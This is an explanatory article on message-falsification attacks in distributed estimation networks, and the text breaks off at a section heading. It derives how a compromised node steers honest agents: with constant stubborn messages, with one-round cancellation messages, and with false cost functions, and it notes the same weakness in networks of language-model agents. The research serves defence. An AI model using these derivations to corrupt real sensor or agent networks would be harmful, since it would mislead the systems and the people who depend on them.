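# Message-falsification attacks on distributed learning networks

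## What is a distributed learning network, and what can a compromised node do in it?

A distributed learning network is a group of agents (sensors, robots or computers) that estimate an unknown quantity together without a central computer. Each agent takes its own measurements, keeps a running estimate and exchanges it with its neighbours, the few agents within reach. Engineers use such networks to monitor power grids, track targets and run transport systems. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) lists their advantages as having no single point of failure, less traffic, quick local decisions and room for more sensors. However, every agent's estimate depends on messages from others, so an attacker who takes over one agent can send its neighbours false estimates, which they average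 into their own. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation* (2020) calls this message falsification and says the attacker aims to make the normal agents converge to a state the attacker has selected.

Suppose a network of sensors is used to locate a chemical leak. Each sensor measures its distance and direction to the leak imprecisely. Because the sensors' errors are independent, averaging their estimates partly cancels the errors and locates the leak more accurately than one sensor could alone. But the sensors have short-range radios, so they can't pool all their estimates at once. Instead, each one repeatedly averages its estimate with those of its neighbours, and information spreads through the network hop by hop.

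### Averaging with neighbours

The neighbourhood of agent $k$, written $\mathcal N_k$, consists of $k$ and every agent it exchanges messages with. When $k$ averages, it gives each member $l$ of the neighbourhood a combination weight $a_{lk}$. The weights $k$ assigns are never negative and add up to 1. Sayed (2012), in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, interprets $a_{lk}$ as a measure of how much $k$ trusts what it receives from $l$.

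The simplest networks do nothing but average. In a consensus update, agent $k$ replaces its value $x_k(i)$ at step $i$ with

$$x_k(i+1)=\sum_{l\in\mathcal N_k} a_{lk}\,x_l(i).$$

Suppose three sensors stand in a row, with readings of 9, 10 and 14, and only the middle one can reach both others. The Metropolis rule, a common way to set the weights, gives each neighbour a weight of 1 divided by the size of the larger of the two sensors' neighbourhoods, counting the sensor itself. Each sensor gives the remaining weight to its own value. Here each neighbour gets a weight of one third. After one step the values are 9.33, 11 and 12.67, and after two they are 9.89, 11 and 12.11. All three approach 11, the mean of the readings, although the outer sensors never communicate directly. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, state the general result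 that if the network is connected and neighbours weight each other equally, every agent converges to the mean of the starting values.

The weights determine how much each sensor's reading affects the result. If each sensor in the row instead gave equal weight to every sensor in its neighbourhood, the three would settle at about 10.86, because the middle sensor has more neighbours and its reading would count for more.

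### Learning from a stream of data

Consensus only blends numbers that the agents already hold. Sensors that keep measuring also need a way to learn from each new reading, and the usual one is the least-mean-squares (LMS) filter. In one dimension it is very short. Let $w^o$ be the true position of the leak along a line and let a sensor's reading be $d(i)=w^o+v(i)$, where $v(i)$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The sensor moves its estimate $w$ a small fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the newest reading:

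$$w(i)=w(i-1)+\mu\,[\,d(i)-w(i-1)\,].$$

With $\mu=0.1$, an estimate of 8 and a reading of 12, the new estimate is 8.4. Each step multiplies the average error by $1-\mu$, but the estimate keeps fluctuating because the readings are noisy. Its variance $P$ settles at the value that another step leaves unchanged, $P=(1-\mu)^2P+\mu^2\sigma^2$, which gives $P=\mu\sigma^2/(2-\mu)$, or roughly $\mu\sigma^2/2$ when the step size $\mu$ is small. Halving a small $\mu$ therefore roughly halves this variance and doubles the time the estimate takes to settle. Letting $\mu$ shrink towards zero would remove the remaining error, but as Sayed points out, it would also stop the learning, so the network couldn't follow a leak that moves.

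The unknown $w^o$ is a pair of coordinates in the plane. A sensor at position $p_k$ measures its distance $r_k(i)$ from the leak and the direction to it, $u_k(i)$, written as a row of two numbers. Distance equals direction times displacement, $r_k=u_k(w^o-p_k)$, so the sensor can add the known quantity $u_kp_k$ to its distance reading to get $d_k(i)=u_k(i)\,w^o+v_k(i)$. Many estimation problems reduce to this linear form, with $M$ unknowns instead of two.

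A diffusion update joins the two operations. In its adapt-then-combine version, agent $k$ first takes an LMS step on its own data and then averages:

$$\psi_k(i)=w_k(i-1)+\mu_k\,u_k(i)^{\mathsf T}\,[\,d_k(i)-u_k(i)\,w_k(i-1)\,]$$

$$w_k(i)=\sum_{l\in\mathcal N_k}a_{lk}(i)\,\psi_l(i)$$

The bracket in the first line is the difference between the reading and the value predicted by the old estimate $w_k(i-1)$. The transpose $u_k(i)^{\mathsf T}$ turns that difference into a correction along the measured direction, and $\mu_k$ is agent $k$'s step size. The result is the intermediate estimate $\psi_k(i)$, which $k$ sends out while keeping its raw readings to itself. In the second line, $k$ averages its own intermediate estimate with those of its neighbours, using weights that have a time index because they may change from step to step. If $k$ gives itself a weight of 1 and its neighbours 0, the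 second line leaves its intermediate estimate unchanged, which is non-cooperative learning.

Agents can also average first and learn second. Zhao and Sayed (2012), in *Performance Limits for Distributed Estimation Over LMS Adaptive Networks*, explain that learning first, known as adapt-then-combine, does better because the messages already include the latest data and are likely to be less noisy. Unlike consensus, diffusion doesn't force the agents to agree exactly, and each estimate fluctuates within some distance of the truth.

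### What cooperation gains

That distance has a standard measure, the mean-square deviation (MSD): the average of the squared distance between an agent's estimate and its true state, taken after the learning has settled. For agents that work alone, the one-dimensional calculation carries over, with a factor $M$ for the number of unknowns, and the average over the network is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu M\bar\sigma^2$, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the mean noise variance of the agents. For $N$ agents that cooperate by diffusion it is about

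$$\mathrm{MSD}\approx\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\mu M\bar\sigma^2}{2},$$

an $N$-fold improvement. Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks with Adversaries*, use this figure as the yardstick for what an attack destroys and what a defence gives up. In their simulations $N=100$, $M=2$, $\mu=0.01$ and the noise variance lies between 0.15 and 0.2. Put into the formulas, those settings give an MSD of about 0.00175 for agents alone and, if all hundred were after the same target, 0.0000175 together. In plain distance the typical error falls from about 0.04 to 0.004, since distance improves only with the square root of $N$.

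The $N$-fold gain depends on several conditions. Zhao and Sayed derive a more general expression, in which the MSD is proportional to $\sum_k y_k^2\sigma_k^2$. Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance of agent $k$, and $y_k$ is the long-run share of that agent's data in every agent's estimate; the shares sum to 1. When the weights each agent gives and the weights it receives both sum to 1, every share equals $1/N$ and the $N$-fold gain follows. The derivation also assumes small and equal step sizes, independent noise, data with the same statistics at every agent and, most importantly, a single $w^o$ common to all agents.

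Even then, the improvement is an average over the network, and a good sensor can do worse by cooperating. Zhao and Sayed simulate a pair of agents with noise variances of 0.01 and 0.002. If the two split their weights evenly, the formula predicts that both will perform like a lone agent with variance 0.003, which is better for the first and worse for the second. Weights inversely proportional to the noise variance lower that figure to about 0.0017, so both gain. This is a reason to let agents set their weights by the apparent quality of what they receive, even without an attacker. In a simulated network of 20 agents, a closely related error measure was about 7 decibels (a factor of five) lower with such noise-aware weights than with a central computer running ordinary LMS on all the data. Metropolis weights, which ignore noise, came within 1 decibel of the central computer.

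### Networks with more than one task

The assumption of a single $w^o$ fails when there are two leaks. In a multi-task network, the agents have different but related true states $w_k^o$, and no agent knows in advance which neighbours share its state. Li and colleagues place one target at (0.1, 0.1) and another at (0.9, 0.9), and assign each of their hundred agents to one of them.

Fixed weights work badly in such a network. If the agents were split evenly between two targets and thoroughly mixed, plain averaging would draw all their estimates towards the midpoint, where there is no target. *Design and Analysis of Robust Resilient Diffusion over Multi-Task Networks* (2022) states that a node with a distinct state makes it harder for its neighbours to estimate theirs. The common remedy is adaptive weights. Each agent recomputes its weights from the messages it receives, giving more weight to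 neighbours whose estimates are close to its own. Agents with different targets gradually reduce each other's weights to almost zero, and agents with the same target form clusters. In the two-target simulation without an attacker, Li and colleagues removed every link on which both weights had fallen below 0.01, and only links between agents with the same target remained.

So the network sorts itself without anyone telling it who belongs with whom. But the sorting relies entirely on what the neighbours send.

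### The insider

Attacks on sensor networks come from outside or inside. *Social learning for resilient data fusion against data falsification attacks* (2018) gives denial of service as the typical outside attack, in which the attacker exploits the openness of radio to disrupt communication. An inside attacker takes control of sensors by infecting them with malware or physically replacing them, and the same paper notes that engineers generally consider this kind of attack more dangerous. Sensors are vulnerable because many are left unguarded in the open. Chen and Kar (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, note that the quality of an inference depends critically on the trustworthiness of the devices that produce the data.

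A compromised node is a full member of the network, with a valid identity, and its neighbours include its messages in their averages. In the diffusion update it controls only its own message $\psi_a(i)$, which reaches neighbour $k$ multiplied by the weight $a_{ak}(i)$. It can't alter the state of an honest agent or tamper with messages between two honest agents, as He and colleagues specify. The attacker is therefore weaker than it may sound, because all its influence has to pass through an average that the victim computes with weights the victim sets.

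How freely a compromised node can choose its messages depends on the channel. Over broadcast radio, everyone in range hears the same transmission, so the node must send one value to all. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, call such a node malicious. A node that can send different values to different neighbours over separate point-to-point links is called Byzantine. If the middle sensor of the three in a row sends 0 to the left and 20 to the right at every step, the outer two drift apart instead of meeting at 11, which a single broadcast value could not make them do. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) and *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) still match the one-value model to wireless sensor and robot networks and the Byzantine model to point-to-point links. Li and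 colleagues assume a Byzantine attacker, which gives it more freedom than it would have if the sensors communicate by broadcast radio.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs no knowledge to send a false number, but may need a good deal to choose one that leads a particular victim to a particular result. Li and colleagues define a strong attacker as one who knows the topology of the network, the stream of data that reaches each targeted agent, and the parameters of the targeted agents' algorithms, such as their step sizes. They suggest that an attacker might learn all this by monitoring traffic, planting a back door in the victims' sensors, and reverse engineering the software. Their weak attacker has only the intermediate estimates that agents in the neighbourhood send one another, and must guess the rest.

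Consensus theorists assume a more capable attacker. In LeBlanc and colleagues' model, malicious nodes know every value in the network, every update rule, and the plans of all the other compromised nodes. This is the right assumption for proving that a defence works, because a defence that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against one who knows less. The weak attacker matters when demonstrating an attack, because success with complete knowledge is little evidence of what a real intruder could do.

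### How many nodes the attacker holds

No defence works if every node is compromised, so the theory limits how many can be. The F-total bound allows at most $F$ compromised nodes in the whole network, while the F-local bound allows at most $F$ among the neighbours of any honest agent. *A "Safe Kernel" Approach for Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus* (2019) notes that the F-total model is a special case of the F-local one, since no neighbourhood can contain more compromised nodes than the whole network does. But a network can meet the local bound with many more than $F$ compromised nodes in total. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, four nodes are compromised but no honest agent has more than one of them as a neighbour, so the network meets the local bound with $F=1$ but needs $F=4$ to meet the total bound. A very large network could contain hundreds of compromised nodes and still meet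 the local bound with $F=1$. The local bound suits agents that see only their own surroundings, and *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) was an early application of it to consensus. For networks whose nodes relay messages over several hops, the two 2025 papers count the compromised nodes within that many hops of an agent.

The bound has two weaknesses. An honest agent cannot count its compromised neighbours, so the designer has to guess $F$ beforehand, and in a network of moving agents the guess must hold at every moment. The number of compromised neighbours may also be the wrong measure. He et al. argue that harm depends on the total weight an honest agent gives to compromised neighbours, so one node with heavy links to everybody can do far more harm than many nodes with negligible weights. A designer can calculate that total for any suspected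 set of nodes if the weights are fixed, but adaptive weights change it in response to messages, including false ones.

### What the attacker wants

The steering attack aims to bring honest agents to a state the attacker has chosen. Li and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker picks messages that minimise, in the long run, the squared distance between the victim's estimate and the chosen state. That state may be fixed, or it may move, as a decoy for a moving target would.

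A second goal is delay, which takes little extra effort once an attacker can steer its victims anywhere. The attacker can change the destination each time they get close, so they never settle. A third possible goal is to prevent agreement, so that honest agents who should share one value end up with several. Most of the earlier work that Li and colleagues review assumed an attacker who wanted this kind of disruption. Steering seems more insidious than disruption because a steered agent converges smoothly, much as a healthy one does, and its learning curve may look normal.

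Resistance to attack means different things in the two kinds of network. For consensus, LeBlanc and colleagues require that the honest agents eventually agree and that their values stay within the range of the honest agents' starting values. An attacker who shifts the result from one end of that range to the other violates neither condition. For diffusion, Li and colleagues require every honest agent to converge to its own true state (strictly, to stay near it, since the step size is constant). This standard is much harder to meet, and it is feasible only because each agent has its own stream of data from which it can estimate that state.

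### False data, broken links and signatures

Message falsification is easy to confuse with two other attacks. One is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts an agent's readings and the agent, still following the rules, reports the estimate it learned from them. The learning step scales down the error. In the one-dimensional example with $\mu=0.01$, a reading that is off by 10 moves the agent's own estimate by 0.1. A false message skips the learning step, and the attacker needs no data to produce it. If the message is off by 10 and comes from a neighbour with a weight of a third, it moves the estimate by more than 3.

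In link tampering, the attacker sits between two honest agents and rewrites what they send. Cryptography defends well against this, because a digital signature no longer matches an altered message. It does not stop a compromised node from signing a false estimate with its own valid key. Other agents can verify from the signature who sent the estimate and that it arrived intact, but not whether the sender's data support it. The network would have to judge that from the node's behaviour.

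Authentication still helps somewhat against insiders. Without it, one captured device could pose as dozens of neighbours (a Sybil attack), which would make any bound on the number of compromised nodes meaningless. Secure broadcast protocols can also guarantee that all honest agents hold identical copies of each message. This prevents a Byzantine node from sending different values to different neighbours, although it can still send the same false value to all of them. But He and colleagues point out that such protocols depend on unconstrained communication, and that a network-wide signature system needs traffic that grows with the square of the network's size, as well as identities that every agent knows. A field of cheap sensors with short-range radios has neither the capacity for that traffic nor a shared set of identities.

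## How can one node steer a network whose weights are fixed?

In the simplest attack on an averaging network, the compromised node sends the same value in every round, which takes no calculation. Suppose three nodes can all reach one another, and each gives a weight of one third to every value, including its own. Two are honest and start at 0 and 2, while the third is compromised and always sends 10. Both honest nodes hold 4 after one round, 6 after two, and 7.33 after three. The gap between the honest mean and 10 shrinks by a third each round, from 9 to 6, 4 and 2.67, and is below 0.1 after twelve rounds.

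The compromised node's first message follows the rules, since an honest sensor that had measured 10 would also have sent 10. The three would then have settled at 4, the mean of their readings. The compromised node breaks the rules from the second round on, when it should send 4 but keeps sending 10. Researchers who use the same update to model how people influence one another call such a node a stubborn agent.

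### Why the honest readings disappear

The vector $x(i)$ holds the agents' values at round $i$, and the matrix $A$ holds their weights, with one row per agent listing the weights that agent gives. The consensus update is then $x(i+1)=A\,x(i)$. The matrix $A$ is row-stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1. Products of row-stochastic matrices are also row-stochastic, so after any number of rounds each agent's value is still a weighted average of the starting values, and the attack changes which agents' starting values count in that average.

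With the stubborn node in last place, the matrix has the form

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}Q & R\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

$Q$ holds the weights that honest agents give themselves and each other, and $R$ holds the weights they give the stubborn node. The last row of the weight matrix belongs to the stubborn node, which gives all its weight to itself and so keeps a fixed value $c$. Let $e(i)$ list the gaps between $c$ and the honest agents' values at step $i$. Since each row of $Q$ and $R$ together sums to 1, the terms in $c$ cancel and $e(i+1)=Q\,e(i)$. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) proves that every eigenvalue of $Q$ has magnitude below 1 whenever the network would have reached consensus without the attack. The powers of $Q$ therefore shrink to zero, so the honest agents' values converge to $c$, which the attacker can choose freely.

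In the example, all four entries of $Q$ are one third. Each round, the honest agents transfer a third of their remaining weight to the stubborn node, which returns none. After three rounds, their own readings make up 8/27 of their estimates, about 30%, and the number 10 makes up the rest. The readings' share approaches zero as the rounds continue.

A low weight only delays this. If a hundred honest agents average equally with each other and one stubborn node, each gives that node a weight of less than 1%, yet the gap still halves about every 70 rounds. The stubborn node's position also affects the speed. In the row of three sensors with weights based on a third, the gaps eventually halve in under two rounds if the middle sensor is stubborn and in about five if an end sensor is. *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices* (2014) bounds this speed for general graphs, using the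 matrix left after deleting the stubborn nodes' rows and columns.

*Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019) shows that a stubborn node can steer a connected network even if only one ordinary agent gives it any weight. An earlier analysis had assumed that every ordinary agent does. With several stubborn nodes, the honest agents' starting values still have no lasting effect, as *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) points out, but the honest agents may no longer agree. If the end sensors in the row stay at 0 and 10, the middle one settles at 5 whatever it measured. Reinforcement learners that average with their neighbours have the same weakness, and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) derives it again for networks of language-model agents.

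### When honest agents keep learning

Sensors that keep measuring have some protection, because each new reading moves the estimate back towards the truth.

Suppose an honest agent gives itself a weight of 0.8 and a compromised neighbour 0.2, with a step size of 0.1 and a true state of 0. The learning half of the diffusion update reduces the agent's estimate $w$ by a tenth on average. If the neighbour always sends 7, the averaging half then gives $0.8\times0.9w+0.2\times7$, or $0.72w+1.4$. An estimate of 5 stays at 5 on average, since $3.6+1.4=5$. An agent that starts at the true state moves on average to 1.4, 2.4 and 3.1, and eventually settles around 5, between the true state and the neighbour's 7.

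For the general case, let $a$ be the attacker's weight, $1-a$ the agent's own, $\mu$ the step size, $w^o$ the true state and $m$ the constant message. The average estimate settles at the value that one more round leaves unchanged:

$$w=(1-a)\left[(1-\mu)w+\mu w^o\right]+a\,m .$$

Solving for $w$ gives

$$w_\infty=\frac{a\,m+(1-a)\mu\,w^o}{a+(1-a)\mu}.$$

This is a weighted average of the message and the truth, in which the message has a share of $a/(a+(1-a)\mu)$, or 71% in the example. The formula also holds for a whole group of honest agents with the same true state, if each gives the attacker a weight of $a$ and divides the rest among the group. To hold them at a chosen state $w^c$, the attacker must send

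$$m=w^c+\frac{(1-a)\mu}{a}\,(w^c-w^o).$$

The second term is the overshoot. In the example, it is 0.4 times the distance from the true state to the chosen one, so the attacker sends 7 to hold the agent at 5. An attacker that doesn't know the weights or the true state can't calculate the overshoot, and if it sends 5, it holds the agent at about 3.6.

A small step size helps the attacker, but the designer needs one to keep the noise down. With $\mu=0.01$, the value in Li and colleagues' simulations, the learning step corrects so little that a message of 5.2 is enough to hold the agent at 5. Reducing the attacker's weight $a$ forces it to send larger values. With the same step size, it must send almost 10 at $a=0.01$ and about 55 at $a=0.001$.

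The message therefore has to lie beyond the chosen state for as long as the attack lasts. The agent at 5 keeps receiving 7, while its own intermediate estimate averages 4.5. If the readings have a noise variance of 0.2, a lone agent's estimate fluctuates by only about 0.1, so a neighbour that stays 2 away is easy to notice. The contrast weakens as the step size falls, because the overshoot is proportional to $\mu$ and the fluctuation only to its square root. At $\mu=0.01$ the overshoot is 0.2 and the fluctuation is about 0.03. Li and colleagues note that the usual answer to this attack was adaptive weights, which shrink for a neighbour whose messages stand out.

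In some algorithms even the overshoot disappears. In *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) study agents that each have a private convex cost function of one variable and together try to find the value that minimises the sum of these functions. At each step $t$, agent $k$ averages its neighbours' values, then moves down the slope of its own function by a distance proportional to a step size $\alpha_t$. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as $1/t$, an honest network with balanced weights converges exactly to the minimiser.

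Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that a single node with a fixed value $\bar x$ defeats this method. Every honest agent converges to $\bar x$ if paths lead from that node to every honest agent, the slopes are bounded and $\alpha_t$ tends to zero. The weight matrices may vary from step to step, but they all contain the stubborn node's row, and their product approaches a matrix in which every row gives all its weight to that node. As the steps shrink, the slopes also lose their influence, which removes the agents' resistance to the stubborn node. In the constant-step formula, the message's share likewise approaches 1 as $\mu$ approaches 0.

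### An attack that works in one round

A more capable attacker doesn't have to wait. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, analyse a server that trains a model with the help of $n$ workers. Each worker sends a vector $V_l$, its estimate of how the model should change, and the server combines them as $\sum_l\lambda_l V_l$ with fixed, non-zero weights. They prove that one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector $U$. The proof is a single line. If the Byzantine worker is number $n$, it sends

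$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\lambda_l V_l\Big),$$

which cancels everything the others sent and puts $U$ in its place.

In the three-agent example, the compromised node would send 28. The honest agents compute $(0+2+28)/3=10$, so they reach in one round a value that they would only approach if the node sent the constant message. From then on, the compromised node sends 10, the same value as the honest agents. Giving the node a smaller weight forces it to send a larger number but doesn't stop it. A weight of zero would stop it, but as Blanchard and colleagues remark, the server would first need a way to detect which worker is Byzantine.

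The lemma assumes that the Byzantine worker knows all the other vectors before it sends its own, and that it can send numbers of any size. These assumptions may not hold for a real attacker. A sensor network that rejects readings outside the physically possible range would block the message of 28, though it would still accept a constant 10 if 10 is a possible reading. The lemma also covers only linear rules. A median, for instance, isn't a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, so the cancellation fails.

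Blanchard and colleagues' network has a central server. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) shows that one Byzantine node can also drive all honest nodes to any position when agents average directly with their neighbours. The Byzantine node can compute a separate message for each neighbour that places it at any chosen position in a single round. More distant agents follow through ordinary averaging.

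### No algorithm is both always optimal and resilient

The attacks described so far exploit particular update rules, and a better rule might detect or resist them. Sundaram and Gharesifard acknowledge that a suitable mechanism could plausibly detect a node that never changes its value. Their second result, however, covers every distributed algorithm that always finds the minimiser of the summed cost functions when all agents are honest, whatever convex functions with bounded slopes the agents have. Under any such algorithm, a single adversary can make all agents converge to any value it chooses, and no agent can detect the attack.

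In the proof, the adversary follows the algorithm faithfully but uses a false cost function. To make the network end at $\bar x$, it adds up the slopes of the other agents' functions at $\bar x$ and invents a convex function whose slope there is the negative of that total. All the slopes now cancel at $\bar x$, so $\bar x$ minimises the sum of the functions, and the algorithm is guaranteed to find it. Because the false function could have been the adversary's real one, the adversary's messages are the same as those of an honest agent with that function.

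Averaging is the special case in which each agent's cost is the squared distance from its own reading, with the slope capped far from the reading to keep it bounded. The sum of these costs is smallest at the mean of the readings. If the honest readings are 0 and 2, an adversary that wants the network to settle on 10 pretends to have read 28, which makes the mean 10, and then follows the update rules. Its messages are 28, 10, 10 and so on, the same as in the one-round attack. A working sensor that had really read 28 would have sent the same messages, and 10 would have been the correct result.

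A network that ignores the reading of 28 protects itself from a lying node, but it gets the wrong answer when the reading is true. More computing power or cleverer monitoring would not resolve this dilemma. Any resilient algorithm must therefore sometimes miss the optimum even when the network has no attackers, and this includes the filter that Sundaram and Gharesifard propose.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the adversary knows every agent's private function. For averaging, though, the adversary needs only the sum of the honest readings, and if its guess is off by 3 in a network of three, the result misses its target by 1. The proof also assumes that the honest functions can be anything, which matters more. Sensors that measure the same leak don't have arbitrary functions, since their data should all point to roughly the same place.

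Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020) state in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* that, with $n$ agents of which up to $f$ may be Byzantine, the honest agents can be sure of their exact optimum only if they have $2f$-redundancy. This means that the summed cost of any $n-2f$ honest agents has the same minimisers as the summed cost of all of them. In the three-agent example with $f=1$, each honest agent alone must already have the right answer. If both had read 1, they could safely ignore a third reading of 28 as an outlier. Their actual readings of 0 and 2 don't meet the condition. Real sensors seldom will, because noise makes exact redundancy difficult to achieve. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) acknowledges this difficulty and proposes an approximate target instead.

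How much error must remain if the honest agents disagree? Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, cite a lower bound for networks with a central server. Let $G^2$ limit the average squared difference between one honest client's gradient and the honest mean, and let $\kappa$ measure how sharply the total cost curves around its minimum. In the simplest case, every algorithm faces some cost functions for which its excess cost is at least

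$$\frac{G^2}{8\kappa}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With a hundred clients, increasing the number of Byzantine clients from one to ten raises this minimum about twelvefold, and at fifty no guarantee remains. If the honest clients' gradients are identical everywhere, $G$ is zero and so is the minimum.

Recent work still accepts the impossibility theorem and looks for information beyond what the theorem assumes that would make exact results possible. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) lists the false cost function among its main difficulties and mentions earlier work that recovers exact results by using measures of trust between agents. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, assume instead that all honest agents draw their data from one distribution.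 Such information is scarcer in a multi-task network, because an honest neighbour with a different target also has data that point to a different solution.

### Selfish agents in a large simulation

These theorems describe the worst case. *Optimization under Attack* (Aldawsari and Pournaras, 2025) measures what happens when the misbehaviour is milder and the number of misbehaving agents varies from one to all. The agents choose from a short list of plans, such as times to run household appliances, and an algorithm called I-EPOS arranges the agents in a tree to coordinate their choices. Information about the combined plans passes up the tree and back down over many rounds. The adversaries are selfish but don't falsify messages. They put a weight $\beta$ on their own comfort and $1-\beta$ on the efficiency of the whole system.

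The simulations covered 30 levels of $\beta$ in three applications built from existing data, with 100 runs for each setting. Aldawsari and Pournaras then used a statistical method to divide the inefficiency scores into low, moderate and high, which they label resilience, vulnerability and collapse.

| Application | Agents | Plans per agent | Inefficiency stays low | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
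| Household energy use | 1,000 | 10 | $\beta$ below 0.8, under 30% adversaries | $\beta$ of 0.9 or more, over 85% adversaries |
| Voting | 266 | 31 | $\beta$ below 0.9, under 50% adversaries | $\beta$ of 0.96 or more, over 70% adversaries |
| Sharing of private data | 72 | 3 | $\beta$ below 0.2, under 20% adversaries | $\beta$ of at least 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the sharing target, over 50% adversaries |

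The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of its study. The abstract reports over 28 billion scenarios, the list of contributions reports over 13 million experiments, and the totals for the three applications add up to about 193 million.

A system can tolerate 30% adversaries even though one is provably enough to steer a network, because the adversaries it tolerates are more limited. A selfish household can only pick one of its ten plans, so it can't send 28 when the sensible range ends at 10, and it isn't trying to move the system to any particular state. The thresholds are also relative, because the method splits any set of scores into three groups. "Collapse" therefore means the worst group for that application, not a fixed level of damage.

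The damage a single attacker does can depend on its position. In the energy application, one completely selfish household ($\beta=1$) produced an inefficiency cost of 272 at the root of the tree, compared with 0.8 at a leaf. When $\beta$ was 0.7 or lower, the inefficiency cost stayed between 0.1 and 0.5 wherever the adversaries were. The root is the only agent whose branch contains the whole network, which probably explains much of the difference. In a connected averaging network, a stubborn node at the edge would also eventually bring the other nodes to its value, but more slowly.

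## Why do weights that favour similar neighbours help an attacker?

Under fixed weights, a neighbour keeps its share of the average whatever it sends. Adaptive weights limit the influence of a stubborn node, because a neighbour whose messages stay far from the agent's own estimate soon gets almost no weight. But they also give a large weight to any neighbour whose messages stay close, and an attacker can keep a compromised node's messages as close as necessary. If the node keeps sending the victim's own estimate, moved very slightly towards the attacker's chosen state, the victim gives it nearly all the weight, and the attacker can steer the victim's estimate to that state.

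### Why agents began to reweight their neighbours

Researchers introduced adaptive weights for networks that had no attacker but whose agents had different objectives. In *Clustering via Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, Zhao and Sayed (2012) simulated 20 agents, half of which had to estimate a vector of three numbers and the other half its negative. When every agent weighted its neighbours equally, the error was so large that Zhao and Sayed called the result catastrophic. With adaptive weights, each agent found its own vector, and the mean-square deviation was about 5 decibels (a factor of three) lower than for agents working alone. When they dropped every link with a weight below 0.05, only links between agents with the same objective remained.

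The weights are designed to bring agent $k$'s new estimate as close as possible, on average, to its true state $w_k^o$. If the errors in different messages are uncorrelated, the best weight for each message is proportional to the inverse of its expected squared distance from $w_k^o$. This extends the inverse-variance weighting used for noisy sensors by treating a neighbour with a different target as a very noisy sensor.

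No agent can apply this rule directly, because $w_k^o$ is the very thing it is trying to find. Zhao and Sayed therefore put the agent's previous estimate $w_k(i-1)$ in place of the true state, and a running average in place of the expectation:

$$\gamma_{lk}^2(i)=(1-\nu)\,\gamma_{lk}^2(i-1)+\nu\,\|\psi_l(i)-w_k(i-1)\|^2$$

$$a_{lk}(i)=\frac{\gamma_{lk}^{-2}(i)}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal N_k}\gamma_{mk}^{-2}(i)}$$

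The first line records how far neighbour $l$'s messages have been from $k$'s estimate. The forgetting factor $\nu$ sets how much the newest distance counts. With $\nu=0.01$, the influence of an old distance halves about every 69 rounds. The second line turns these records into weights that add to 1. If three members of a neighbourhood have typical distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the inverse squares are 100, 25 and 1, and the weights are 79%, 20% and 0.8%.

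The agent applies the same formula to its own message, where the distance is $\|\psi_k(i)-w_k(i-1)\|$, the length of its latest learning step. An agent whose readings move its estimate far therefore gives itself less weight.

Other versions of the rule also favour similar neighbours. *Diffusion LMS over Multitask Networks* (2014) derives weights that also depend on the error in the agent's newest reading, but they still tend to fall as a neighbour's estimate gets further away. The 2026 survey by Doostmohammadian and colleagues still presents distance-based weights as a design option, with one constant for how far away a neighbour may be and another for how fast its weight decays. It also describes a minimum-distance rule meant to stop bursts of noise from spreading through the network.

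### What the weights do stop

Adaptive weights work well against a neighbour that is stuck on a distant value. In the two-target simulation by Li and colleagues, an honest agent has its true state at (0.1, 0.1), and the attacker wants the agent at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.566. As before, $\mu=0.01$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is about 0.175. The entries of the measurement vector $u_k$ have a variance of about 1.

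Once the agent has settled, its estimate barely changes on average, but noise still moves it a little each round. Sayed gives the long-run average squared length of a learning step as $\mu^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(R_u)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(R_u)$ is the average squared length of $u_k$, here about 2. This gives 0.000035, so a typical step is about 0.006 long.

Suppose the agent's only neighbour is a stubborn node that always sends (0.5, 0.5). Its squared distance is 0.32, about 9,000 times the agent's own, so it gets a weight of 0.00011 and pulls the agent by about 0.00006 per round. The agent's readings pull it back by about 1% of its displacement per round. The two balance when the agent is 0.006 from its true state, which is 1% of the way to (0.5, 0.5). With a fixed weight of 0.2, the same message would have moved it 96% of the way.

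This explains why adaptive weights had a good reputation. Li and colleagues report that earlier authors considered diffusion resilient to Byzantine agents by itself, and that those authors usually tested it with fixed false values. They also compare adaptive weights to distributed detection. An ordinary detector classifies each neighbour as honest or not, while adaptive weights give it a graded score. Both methods are only as good as the quantity they measure, which here is closeness to the agent's current estimate.

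### A message that stays close

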